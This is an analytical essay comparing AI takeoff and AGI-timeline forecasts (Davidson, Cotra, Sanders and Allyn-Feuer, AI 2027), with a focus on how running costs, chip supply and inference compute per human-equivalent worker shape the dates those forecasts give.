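10,000 AI researchers would need 400 years to do 4 million researcher-years of work. That estimate is too pessimistic, because an AGI that takes only 10²⁸ FLOP to train would probably arrive early, before progress had become so much harder. If a doubling still took 40,000 researcher-years, the AIs would need four years on their own, twice as long as the 20,000 human researchers. But if each AI were 60 times as productive as a person, they would need less than a month. The speed of takeoff in this case therefore depends on the AIs'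 productivity, which is a rough guess.

At the other end of the table, a trillion AIs could do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two minutes. No developer could test new algorithms that fast, and Davidson says compute for experiments becomes a limit even when a doubling takes a couple of weeks. Changing F by a factor of two therefore makes no practical difference with that many AIs.

The table varies F while keeping the training requirement fixed, but a larger model raises both. If a larger model raises F tenfold and training compute 100-fold, the developer needs a cluster 100 times as large, which can run ten times as many copies as before. The developer has to wait longer to afford that cluster but ends up with more AI workers. If F instead rises tenfold because the model needs ten times as much reasoning for each task, the cluster is no larger and can run only a tenth as many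 workers.

### Whether there are enough chips

The number of AIs needed depends on which workers they replace. The simulation starts with 1.6 million people in software research and 16 million in hardware research, though Davidson says both figures are 10 to 100 times too high. Replacing everyone's cognitive work takes far more AIs, perhaps enough to do the work of three billion people.

If the largest training run uses 10% of the world's yearly computing capacity, the world can perform ten times the training requirement in a year. The table below is a rough calculation of when chips run short, using Davidson's central F of 10¹⁷ and his productivity factors, and assuming that software and hardware research can each use 10% of the world's computing capacity and the whole economy can use all of it.

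| Work to replace | People | Effective FLOP/s needed | Chips run short if AGI takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.6 million | 2.7 × 10²¹ | about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Hardware research | 16 million | 2.7 × 10²² | about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| All cognitive work | 3 billion | 5 × 10²⁵ | about 1.6 × 10³² FLOP |

Davidson's remarks are broadly consistent with this. He says that a lack of runtime compute holds back the automation of software research only if the training requirement is extremely low. For hardware research, he gives the example of a requirement below 10³¹ FLOP, with a note to himself to confirm it.

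A shortage of chips therefore limits automation of the economy long before it limits automation of research. If AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP to train, the world would have enough chips to replace its AI researchers but only a small fraction of its office workers. The automated researchers would then improve algorithms and chips, which would shorten the time until AI could replace other workers. In the simulation, the world can typically run ten billion AGIs less than two years after it trains the first one.

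At Davidson's median training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, F could be about 6,000 times higher before there were too few chips to replace everyone. Much of that margin comes from better algorithms. If they had made training 1,000 times more efficient without reducing runtime compute, F could be only about six times higher.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer argues that Davidson's way of counting algorithmic progress may also understate the gain in training efficiency. Davidson multiplies physical compute by an efficiency factor that is the same for small and large runs. Published measurements of language models suggest that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with the size of the run. The reviewer calculates that at 10³⁶ FLOP, this one improvement would be worth about 150 times more than measurements at 10²⁴ FLOP imply. If so, developers would train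 AGI with fewer physical chips than Davidson expects, and those chips would run fewer copies unless the same improvements also reduced F.

The stock of chips is also uncertain. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spent about ten hours on an estimate for Davidson. He estimated that the world's discrete graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, which would have been enough to replace about 38,000 workers at the simulation's default F. Including the processors in phones and other devices raises the total tenfold, but many of them are badly suited to AI. Davidson thinks the estimates could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude, and he considers it a weakness that the simulation doesn't distinguish AI chips from others.

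On the discussion page for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a commenter suggests that a copied design could cut the price of a chip for running AI from $25,000 to about $2,000. Someone replies that the simulation includes the cost of runtime compute, but that training dominates, taking about 10¹³ times as much compute as running an AGI for a human work year.

This ratio compares training with a single worker, while the worry about chips concerns the whole workforce. The reply still holds at the default settings, where replacing three billion people for a year would take about 0.03% of the compute in the training run. At a training requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, though, the run would use only as much compute as about 83,000 work years. Replacing three billion people for a year would then take about 36,000 times as much compute as training the AI, and chips for running it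 would be the main cost.

### Trading runtime compute for training compute

The models described so far use spare runtime compute only to run more AIs, but developers may also be able to use it to make each AI more capable. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines several techniques for trading training compute against runtime compute. Developers can prune a trained model by removing some of its parameters, which reduces the compute needed to run it but usually makes it less capable. They can also have a model reason step by step before answering, which makes it more capable but uses more runtime compute.

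Davidson considers a version of his simulation in which spare runtime compute makes up for too little training. He suggests that 100 times the runtime compute could make up for having a tenth of the training compute. In this version, AI can automate software research much earlier, because that research employs few people and leaves most of the available compute unused.

The saving is smaller than this exchange rate suggests, because the world has fewer chips at the earlier date. If developers use a training run ten times smaller, each AI needs 100 times as much runtime compute, while the world has about a tenth as much effective compute. Each tenfold reduction in training compute therefore cuts the ratio of available to required runtime compute by a factor of about 1,000.

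Given the figures in the table above, if training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, a world with just enough compute to train it would have about 10⁷ times the runtime compute needed to replace its software researchers. Using this surplus to run AI would allow a training run about 200 times smaller. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, AI could then automate software research nearly five years sooner. If training takes 10³⁰ FLOP, the surplus is only about twelvefold, and the same tradeoff saves about nine months.

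The exchange also makes the date depend on F when the training requirement is large. Without the exchange, a tenfold error in F at a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP would only reduce a huge surplus of AIs. But when developers can trade that surplus for smaller training runs, they do so until just enough AIs are left. A tenfold higher F therefore reduces how much training compute they can save, which in the example delays the automation of software research by about eight months.

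The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that the simulation turns off the trade-off between training and runtime compute, although the results are very sensitive to it and developers have strong reasons to use it. It is uncertain how far the trade-off extends. The reviewer quotes Davidson as saying the evidence supports it for a few orders of magnitude, while theory seems to allow it almost indefinitely. The reviewer sees no conflict, because one theoretical analysis also gives a limit of about three orders of magnitude. If that limit applies to the extra runtime compute, developers can reduce the training run by a factor of about 30 at Davidson's exchange rate. In the example, they would then have more AIs than they need, and F would again have little effect on the date.

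The reviewer also thought that a new way of prompting or combining language models might lead to AGI within a few years. Step-by-step reasoning already seemed to the reviewer like a qualitative advance, which measures of algorithmic efficiency can't capture. Such advances would make AGI arrive sooner but increase the compute needed for each task, so there would be fewer AI workers when it arrived.

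### Sensitivity to the other assumptions

The training requirement and the effective compute gap affect the forecast more directly than F. Without feedback from automation, the length of takeoff is

Years from 20% to 100% = effective compute gap / yearly growth of the largest training run

with both measured in orders of magnitude. In an example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows by 30% a year and chips and algorithms by 40% each. These are continuous rates, which add up to 110%, or about half an order of magnitude a year. A gap of four orders of magnitude then takes about eight years to cross, and each additional one takes two more years. F doesn't appear in the formula.

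Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, but one or eight wouldn't surprise him. He lowers it to two or three if AGI requires 10³⁰ FLOP and raises it to five or six if it requires 10³⁸ or more. His evidence from language model benchmarks suggests about five. Comparisons of brain size between and within species suggest two or three, but they don't account for some human tasks being far easier for AI than others. The reviewer considers many of these figures lower limits and thinks Davidson should favour the largest instead of averaging them. Doing so would lengthen takeoff by several years, about as much as a hundredfold change in the gap would.

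The table compares the effects of making each assumed value ten times larger, if training runs grow by half an order of magnitude a year. It leaves out the trade-off between training and runtime compute.

| Assumption made ten times larger | Date of the first AGI | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement, same gap | about 2 years later | little direct change |
| Effective compute gap, same requirement for AGI | somewhat earlier, because weaker AI starts helping sooner | about 2 years longer |
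| F, if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP | slightly later, because research is slower | slightly longer |
| F, if AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP | later, because fewer AIs help with research | up to about 3 years longer if chips are short only for the hardest tasks |

The three years in the last row are how long the world's runtime compute takes to grow tenfold at Davidson's rates after the wake-up, before AI speeds up that growth. Runtime compute grows more slowly than the largest training run because moving chips into that run doesn't add to the world's stock. Davidson expects algorithmic efficiency to be doubling in less than six months by the time of AGI, which would shorten the wait. But that speed requires many AI researchers, and a shortage of chips would reduce their number.

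Davidson also ran the simulation with and without the speed-up from AI automation. Each scenario's name describes how long AGI takes to arrive and how much its assumptions favour a fast takeoff.

| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100%, with speed-up | Without speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timeline, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timeline, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
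| Medium timeline, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timeline, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

These results give a rough upper limit on how much a high F could slow the growth of training runs. If AIs were so expensive to run that they contributed nothing to research or the economy, getting from the first training requirement to the second would take 14 years in the medium best-guess scenario, instead of five. The world might then need more time to make enough chips for AIs to replace everyone. In the aggressive scenario, a high F could add at most about half a year between the two training requirements.

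Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* reports results from 10,000 runs that vary the assumptions to show their combined uncertainty. In the *Monte Carlo analysis*, where the median training requirement is about 10³⁶ FLOP, going from 20% to 100% automation takes a median of 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the same website, gives a median of 3.6 years and puts AGI in 2045 rather than 2043, so differences of a year or two mean little.

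The training requirement also affects whether economic growth accelerates gradually. Davidson reports a 74% chance that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, assuming a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP, and a 49% chance assuming a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

The *Monte Carlo analysis* also lists separate dates for AGI and for full automation of the economy, which requires enough runtime compute. The median dates are only about a month apart. At the 10th percentile, where low training requirements are more common, full automation comes half a year after AGI, as expected if chips are scarce mainly when AGI takes little compute to train. But at the 80th percentile, full automation comes slightly before AGI, so the wait for chips can't fully explain the difference between the dates.

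Epoch AI also analyses which assumptions matter most, but calls its analysis superficial. The reviewer criticises Davidson's sensitivity analysis for changing one assumption at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. This method is especially misleading for F. At the default training requirement, there are far more AIs than the simulation needs, so even a hundredfold increase in F leaves enough of them. If the training requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP, the same increase would leave too few to replace the world's hardware researchers. The reviewer asks for tests that vary pairs of assumptions together, and F and the training requirement would be an obvious first pair.

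## Forecasts whose definitions make running cost decisive

Cotra and Davidson calculate their dates without comparing the hourly cost of running an AI with a wage. Other forecasters define the milestone to include a limit on running cost, so an AI that can do the work counts only when it is cheap enough or when enough copies can run. This limit delays the milestone by a few months in some forecasts and by decades in others.

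### Human-level work for $25 an hour

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that asked how likely AGI is by 2043. Its rules defined AGI roughly as AI that can quickly and affordably learn almost any task of economic or strategic value, then do it for about what a human costs or less. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took this definition literally. On their reading, an AI that surpasses people at everything but costs far more than they do would not qualify, nor would a cheap AI with large gaps in its abilities.

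"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" lists ten steps that must all succeed by 2043. It estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiplies the results.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running cost falls below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
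| Manufacturers produce cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Running cost is the least likely step, but other steps also keep the total low. If the AI were certain to cost less than $25 an hour, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. Making chip and power production certain as well would raise it to 5.4%, and doing the same for robots would raise it to 9%. That 9% is the product of the 24% probability of completing both software steps and the 38% probability of avoiding all five possible derailments. A forecaster interested in remote work, like Cotra, could drop the robot step, but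 even with the cost step at 100%, the total would be only about 4%.

### What the 16% depends on

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and criticise Carlsmith's and Cotra's much lower figures. Their range is 10,000 to 100,000 times Cotra's central value of F. The table shows how this difference changes the price of an hour, starting from Epoch AI's figure of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and applying the three price trends discussed earlier.

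| F, in FLOP/s | 2025 | 2043, price halves every 2.5 years | Every 3 years | Every 4.1 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | $8.60 | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.41 |
| 10¹⁸ | $860 | $5.80 | $13 | $41 |
| 10²⁰ | $86,000 | $580 | $1,300 | $4,100 |
| 10²¹ | $860,000 | $5,800 | $13,000 | $41,000 |

The hardware forecast matters less than the brain estimate. For the AI to run at $25 an hour in 2043, it can use at most 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the fastest hardware trend and 6 × 10¹⁷ on the slowest. These limits differ by a factor of seven, while the estimates of F differ by a factor of at least 10,000. An AI that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would meet the $25 limit on every trend, and one that needs 10²⁰ would exceed it on every trend. If prices halve every three years, the cost of running an AI that needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s falls to $25 an hour around 2060, or around 2070 for one that needs 10²¹.

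Sanders and Allyn-Feuer get their 16% from a grid of cases, but a simpler calculation gives a similar number. Suppose uncertainty about F follows a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If the curve is centred on 3 × 10²⁰, the middle of their range, the AI has about a 13% chance of costing less than $25 an hour in 2043 on the three-year trend. If it is centred on Cotra's 10¹⁶, the chance is about 87%, and the product of all ten steps becomes 2.2%.

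The high brain estimate is possible but hard to defend as a central figure. It lies near the unlikely upper end of Carlsmith's range, about where a program would imitate every neuron in great detail. An employer needs only the finished work, and language models already do some of that work at about 10¹³ FLOP/s. They can't do every job, and the contest definition covers nearly all valuable tasks, so the hardest ones could need far more compute. But for the average to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s, those tasks would have to need an extraordinary amount.

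The choice of $25 matters much less. A ceiling of $2.50 would lower the permitted F tenfold and make the step harder, but it would not change which of the two brain estimates passes.

### Whether the steps overlap

Multiplying ten probabilities gives a misleadingly low answer if the same obstacle lowers several of them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* asks what the 60% probability in the first step refers to. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer support that figure with evidence about how complicated projects go wrong, yet they lower the estimate again in later steps for algorithms that exist but take too long to be useful. If the first step already covers some of these failures, the forecast counts them twice. Correcting this would not change the total much, since even raising the first step to 100% makes the product only 1.7 times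 larger.

Another exchange in the same discussion is about whether AI could help with the later steps. One side argues that an AGI can't speed up construction of the chips and power plants needed to train it, because it doesn't exist yet. In this view, only its predecessors can help, such as better narrow AI or human-level AI that is still expensive, and they aren't expected to cause a productivity explosion in building factories. The other side agrees only in part, and points out that Sanders and Allyn-Feuer themselves set a much higher bar for transformative AGI than for these predecessors.

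The gap between those two bars matters for the cost step. An AI that costs $1,000 an hour fails their definition, but a chip company might pay that for an excellent engineer. If such an AI arrived in 2035, it would have eight years to make chips and algorithms cheaper. A forecast that extends the price trends of human research leaves out this effect. The AI would help less with producing chips, since factories take years to build even with good designs.

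F also links running cost to the number of chips that must be produced. With chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one worker needs 100,000 chips if F is 10²⁰ but only ten if F is 10¹⁶. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer estimate chip production on the assumption that the cost step has already succeeded, so their 46% should account for this link. Producing enough chips would not be certain even with the lower F, because a billion workers running at once would still need ten billion of them.

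### The superhuman coder

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Its supporting *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) concerns a narrower milestone than AGI, the "superhuman coder". A company has one if it could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Coding includes implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expect AI companies to use about that share of their compute to automate research when the milestone is reached.

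Thirty times as many agents at 30 times the speed do the work of 900 top engineers for each engineer on the staff. If F is the FLOP/s needed to match one top engineer at coding, N is the number of engineers and R is now all the company's FLOP/s, the condition is

900 × N × F ≤ 0.05 × R

or F ≤ R / (18,000 × N).

A hypothetical company might have 1,000 research engineers and a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and renting for $2 an hour. F could then be at most 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, about 1/180 of Cotra's central figure. The 5% share of the chips would cost $100,000 an hour and have to match the output of 900,000 engineers, so the equivalent of one engineer's hour of coding would cost 11 cents. The definition doesn't mention wages, but an AI that met it at this company would be far cheaper than any engineer.

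Whether the condition is met depends on the company as well as the AI. With ten times as many chips, F could be ten times larger, while hiring more engineers would make the condition harder to meet.

Lifland and Jurkovic include running cost in both of their forecasting methods. The first extrapolates the AI's time horizon, or how long a person takes to do the tasks the AI can complete. They count only tasks that the AI completes at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They then add the time the AI would need to become 30 times faster and cheaper than the best human researchers. Their median estimate for this added time is four months, with an 80% interval from half a month to 30 months. The added time is fairly short because the AI in METR's tests already cost about a tenth to a fifth as much as people on average.

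The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR compared AI agents with human experts. The AI's compute may not cost more than paying people for the same results. Suppose paying people to do four tasks would cost $100, $200, $400 and $800, and the AI solves two of them. Its budget is $700 whichever two it solves, because the rule adds the cost of the two cheapest tasks to $200 for each task it failed.

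From there, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long AI would take to cross seven further gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without outside feedback, at the 2024 pace of progress. One of the gaps is cost and speed, for which Lifland's median is 6.9 months, Jurkovic's is six, and that of forecasters at the company FutureSearch is 13.5. In each case, this is about a sixth of the sum of the medians for all seven gaps. The upper ends of the intervals for cost and speed are three to four years.

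Lifland bases his estimate on how fast the cost of a given AI ability has fallen. If the cost falls tenfold per year, the AI becomes 30 times cheaper in about a year and a half. Whether it also becomes faster depends on why it gets cheaper. An agent that finishes a task with a thirtieth of the tokens, at the same price and speed per token, is 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster. If the saving comes from lower token prices, speed improves much less. In one comparison, costs fell about 300-fold while speed rose only 3.5-fold.

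But a thirtyfold saving doesn't always satisfy the definition. If an engineer costs $200 an hour, an AI that is 30 times cheaper costs $6.67 for the same work. The invented company's 5% would then pay for the work of 15,000 engineers, or 15 for each human engineer, where the definition requires 900. The AI would have to become another 60 times cheaper, which would take about 1.8 years if its cost fell tenfold each year. A company with more chips per engineer would need a smaller reduction. Unless AI companies have far more compute per engineer by then, the forecast understates the wait.

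Jurkovic guesses that the first systems with the necessary abilities will be "prohibitively expensive" and must become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than a human engineer. He also thinks developers might keep costs low throughout, which would avoid this delay. The method includes any wait for costs to fall to the human level in the earlier gaps, because their milestones already require that cost. But Lifland and Jurkovic estimate those gaps mainly from trends in ability, so the forecast could omit a long wait for lower prices.

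Lifland and Jurkovic's original medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2027 to 2028 across the two models. Lifland's updates in May 2025 moved his medians to 2029 and 2030. In a disclaimer added that December, he and Jurkovic warn that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

### The automated coder

AI Futures (2025), the group behind AI 2027, replaced that forecast with a new model and a new first milestone, the "automated coder", which is an AI that can replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. If it replaced the human coders at a present-day project, it would have to be as productive as they would be without AI.

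This condition is much easier to meet, because the AI only has to match the staff's output, not produce hundreds of times as much. If the invented company again used 5% of its chips, each engineer's replacement could run on 50 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, for $100 an hour. That is 900 times the allowance for the superhuman coder. An AI that needs Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost $20 an hour and would qualify. The new milestone can therefore arrive when AI is only moderately cheaper than an engineer.

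AI Futures dates the automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons and guessing how long a horizon the coder needs. The model adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Unlike the earlier forecast, it has no separate step for cost and speed. Running cost still enters the forecast indirectly, because the agents whose results it extrapolates mostly cost less than people. This check would fail if developers reached longer horizons by spending much more on each task.

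Other assumptions move the date further than the old cost step did. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for being too sensitive to the shape of the time-horizon trend. One parameter, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures' old model, with median values, put the superhuman coder in January 2027, while its new model puts it in December 2031. AI Futures attributes about two years of the difference to a smaller effect from early research automation, and about one year each to new parameter values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the limited compute for experiments, and doesn't list running cost as a cause.

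### The definitions compared

The table shows how each definition and its forecast treat the three conditions for affordability.

| Milestone | Training affordability | Cost parity | Supply condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's transformative AI | Not in the definition, but she calculates it | Loosely in the definition, not in the calculation | Implied by use "everywhere", not in the calculation |
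| Davidson's full automation | Not in the definition, but the simulation calculates it | Implied by "profitable", but he assumes it | In the definition, and the simulation calculates it |
| Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's transformative AGI | The definition requires affordable training, but no step estimates it separately | In the definition, with an estimate of 16% | A separate step, with an estimate of 46% |
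| Superhuman coder | In neither; the forecast uses growth in compute | Implied by the number of agents; the forecast estimates the months needed | In the definition, for one company; the forecast estimates it together with cost |
| Automated coder | In neither; the model uses growth in compute | In neither | Implied by replacing one project's coders, with no separate calculation |

### Three test cases

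An AI that could do every job but cost $10,000 an hour to run would not meet Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's definition, because that price is 400 times their ceiling. It would also not fit Cotra's description of a virtual human, who works about as cheaply as a real one. It would still count in her calculation, which requires only that the training run be affordable.

This AI would fail Davidson's profitability test for almost every task. His simulation would not apply that test, but it would probably still account for the high running cost because it counts chips. If the training run cost $100 billion at the same chip prices, it used only as much computation as ten million hours of the AI's work. A cluster that completed the run in four months could then run about 3,400 copies. A world with ten times as many chips could run 34,000, far too few to replace the cognitive work of three billion people.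 The simulation would therefore show an AGI but not full automation.

At the hypothetical company, 5% of the chips could run only ten of these AI engineers. A superhuman coder must do the work of 900,000 engineers and an automated coder must replace 1,000, so this AI qualifies as neither.

If an AI costs less than a human wage but only 10,000 copies can run, it passes Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's cost step and fails their step for chip production. It is cheap enough for Cotra's virtual human definition, but 10,000 copies are too few to be "everywhere", as that definition requires. They might be enough under her 2022 definition if they all did AI research. The date her calculation gives does not depend on how many copies can run.

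In Davidson's terms, AI can readily perform the tasks but can't fully automate them. With his 60-fold productivity advantage, the copies do the work of 600,000 people. That is too few to replace the world's AI software researchers if there are 1.6 million of them, as in the simulation, but more than enough if that number is as inflated as Davidson thinks.

If one company controlled all the copies and could run them on 5% of its compute, they would qualify as a superhuman coder at a company with up to 333 engineers, provided each copy worked 30 times as fast as the best engineer. If each copy worked only as fast as the best engineer, the limit would be 11 engineers. The same copies could qualify as an automated coder by replacing up to 10,000 coders, even if each copy only matched one person. Too few copies to matter to the world economy could therefore transform a single AI company.

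Suppose an AI costs $1 an hour to run on 95% of tasks and $10,000 an hour on the rest. If it does everything, the average is about $500 an hour, 20 times the limit in Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's definition. If a person paid $36 an hour does the expensive 5%, the average falls to $2.75. The phrase "nearly all" in the definition allows some exceptions, but they explicitly exclude AI that is cheap but uneven.

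Cotra's definition is more flexible because she allows that AI might transform the economy even if it cannot do every task. If AI did 95% of the work and people moved into the remaining 5%, each person's output could rise up to twentyfold. A twentyfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 35% a year, slightly above her benchmark. Actual growth would probably be slower because of the limits Davidson expects from physical capital.

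Davidson's simulation models this case most directly, because AI can first take over the tasks that need little runtime compute, then the others once there are enough chips. But his measure of takeoff includes the last 5% of tasks, which could extend the measured takeoff by years after most work had changed.

The expensive tasks affect the coding milestones only if some of them are part of coding. If they make up 5% of every engineer's job, people still have to do them, so output can rise at most twentyfold, far short of the 900-fold increase required for a superhuman coder. The AI wouldn't count as an automated coder either, because the company would still need 50 of its 1,000 engineers to do the same work.

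## Measured inference costs against the assumed figures

Language models can now do some work that takes a software engineer an hour or more, so for that work forecasters can estimate F from a model instead of from the brain. These estimates are tens to thousands of times lower than Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. An hour of the work still costs close to what her figure implies, because a dollar buys far fewer FLOP when spent on a model's output than when spent on chips.

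### F for a current model

The estimate multiplies three numbers:

F = active parameters × 2 × tokens per second of human-equivalent work

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token. Epoch AI counts two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Denain and colleagues estimate that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token.

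One way to estimate how many tokens equal an hour of human work is to start from how fast people think, which is about 380 words a minute. That comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 per second. Another is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's software tasks that take a person an hour. It uses between 100,000 and a million, or 28 to 278 per second of the person's time.

| Tokens per second of work | F with 50 billion active parameters | F with 300 billion |
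|---|---|---|
| 8.3 (human thinking speed) | 8 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹² |
| 28 (METR tasks, fewest tokens) | 3 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| 278 (METR tasks, most tokens) | 3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

The highest of these is 60 times lower than 10¹⁶, and the lowest is 12,000 times lower. This is evidence against using Cotra's figure for tasks that models can already do, but much weaker evidence against using it for a whole job. In November 2026, Epoch AI researchers tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from their own office, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch's list of its publications. None met the standard the researchers set for an employee. The abilities the models lack may require much longer reasoning or larger models, and a small share of very demanding work can account for most of the average compute.

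The table also includes only the operations a model needs, but an operator pays for chips that are idle much of the time. Denain and colleagues assume that chips running models achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed. At 5%, the highest estimate requires chips with a combined rating of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Chips run so far below their rated speed mainly because of memory. A model processes its input all at once, which keeps the processors busy, but it generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must again fetch the parameters from memory, along with the stored results of processing the text so far, which grow as the text gets longer. Epoch AI modelled both stages for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and adjusted the results to match 111 test runs of its predecessor on real hardware.

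Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. These recent Nvidia chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with a combined rated speed of about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP/s. Dividing the estimated token output by METR's 28 to 278 tokens per second per worker gives the number of workers the chips could run, and dividing the rated speed by that number gives the computing capacity each worker takes up.

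| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all these chips | AI workers | Rated FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 72 million to 720 million | 6 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 22 million to 220 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 1.8 million to 18 million | 2 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶ |

An agent that keeps a lot of text in context can therefore take up as much capacity as Cotra assumed, even though its model performs far fewer operations per token it writes. The last row probably overstates this, because the calculation assumes the chips process each long input from scratch, while coding agents mostly reuse text they have already processed. The ratings are also for four-bit arithmetic, which is cheaper per operation than the more precise arithmetic in older price estimates.

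Milkweed's estimate of half an H100-hour per expert hour is similar. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, this is a rated 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### Why tokens are a poor unit of work

A token count depends on the task and the model as well as on how much work gets done. Denain and colleagues note that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it, but on METR's tasks it needs 3 to 33 times as many as the thinking-speed figure. Newer models can also do the same work in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Measuring work in tokens would therefore imply that GPT-5.2 did about a ninth as much.

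Tokens also differ in price. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at list prices for the Kimi K3 model. At the lowest reasoning effort, about 90% of the tokens are cached input, which is text the system has already processed and stored. Output makes up 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. An output token costs about 50 times as much as a cached one.

This matters for the table of F because Denain and colleagues price all of GPT-5's tokens on METR's tasks as output, at $10 per million. If those tokens had the same mix of token types and relative prices as Kimi K3's, a million would cost about 70 cents. F would also be lower, since a cached token needs little new computation.

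Cheaper attempts can also fail more often. On one of the five tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, an agent at low effort, given only the original bug report, succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 99% at higher effort. Measuring cost by tokens per attempt would make low effort look better than it is, because it ignores the failures.

Converting output tokens into human labor at human thinking speed can be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees each use about a million output tokens per day, which by this conversion would equal the work of four full-time people per employee. Much of that output is presumably drafts, failed attempts and reasoning that no person would have needed.

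### What an hour costs

Denain and colleagues put the cost of an hour of debugging at $1 to $10 for GPT-5 and $50 to $100 in pay for an engineer. This supports the assumption of cost parity, at least for tasks the model completes. The GPT-5 range includes the $8.60 an hour that Cotra's F implies at 2025 chip prices.

The match comes from two errors that cancel. At $10 per million output tokens, a dollar buys 100,000 tokens, which take between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is 70 to 420 times less computation than the 2025 chip price implies, and less than Cotra expected a dollar to buy in 2020. Low utilisation explains part of the gap. The price also has to cover the developer's profit, and perhaps some of its research. Input tokens cost less, so the gap would be narrower if they were included.

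A forecaster who corrected F but kept the chip price would therefore expect an hour's work to cost 14 cents or less, but customers pay dollars. The price of completed tasks is a better starting point for predicting whether firms will use AI. F is more useful for counting workers, where no second error offsets an error in F.

### Longer tasks

AI agents' costs compare less favourably with human pay as tasks get longer. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) uses a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate against the money spent on the attempt. Ord divided the cost of an attempt by the time a person would take, which gives an hourly rate to compare with the roughly $120 an hour that human engineers cost in METR's data.

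Each agent has what Ord calls a sweet spot, the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. Beyond that length, extra spending brings diminishing gains, and eventually almost none.

| Agent and task | Cost per human hour of work | Share of the engineer's $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, at its sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its final plateau begins | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
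| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3, at its sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | 290% |

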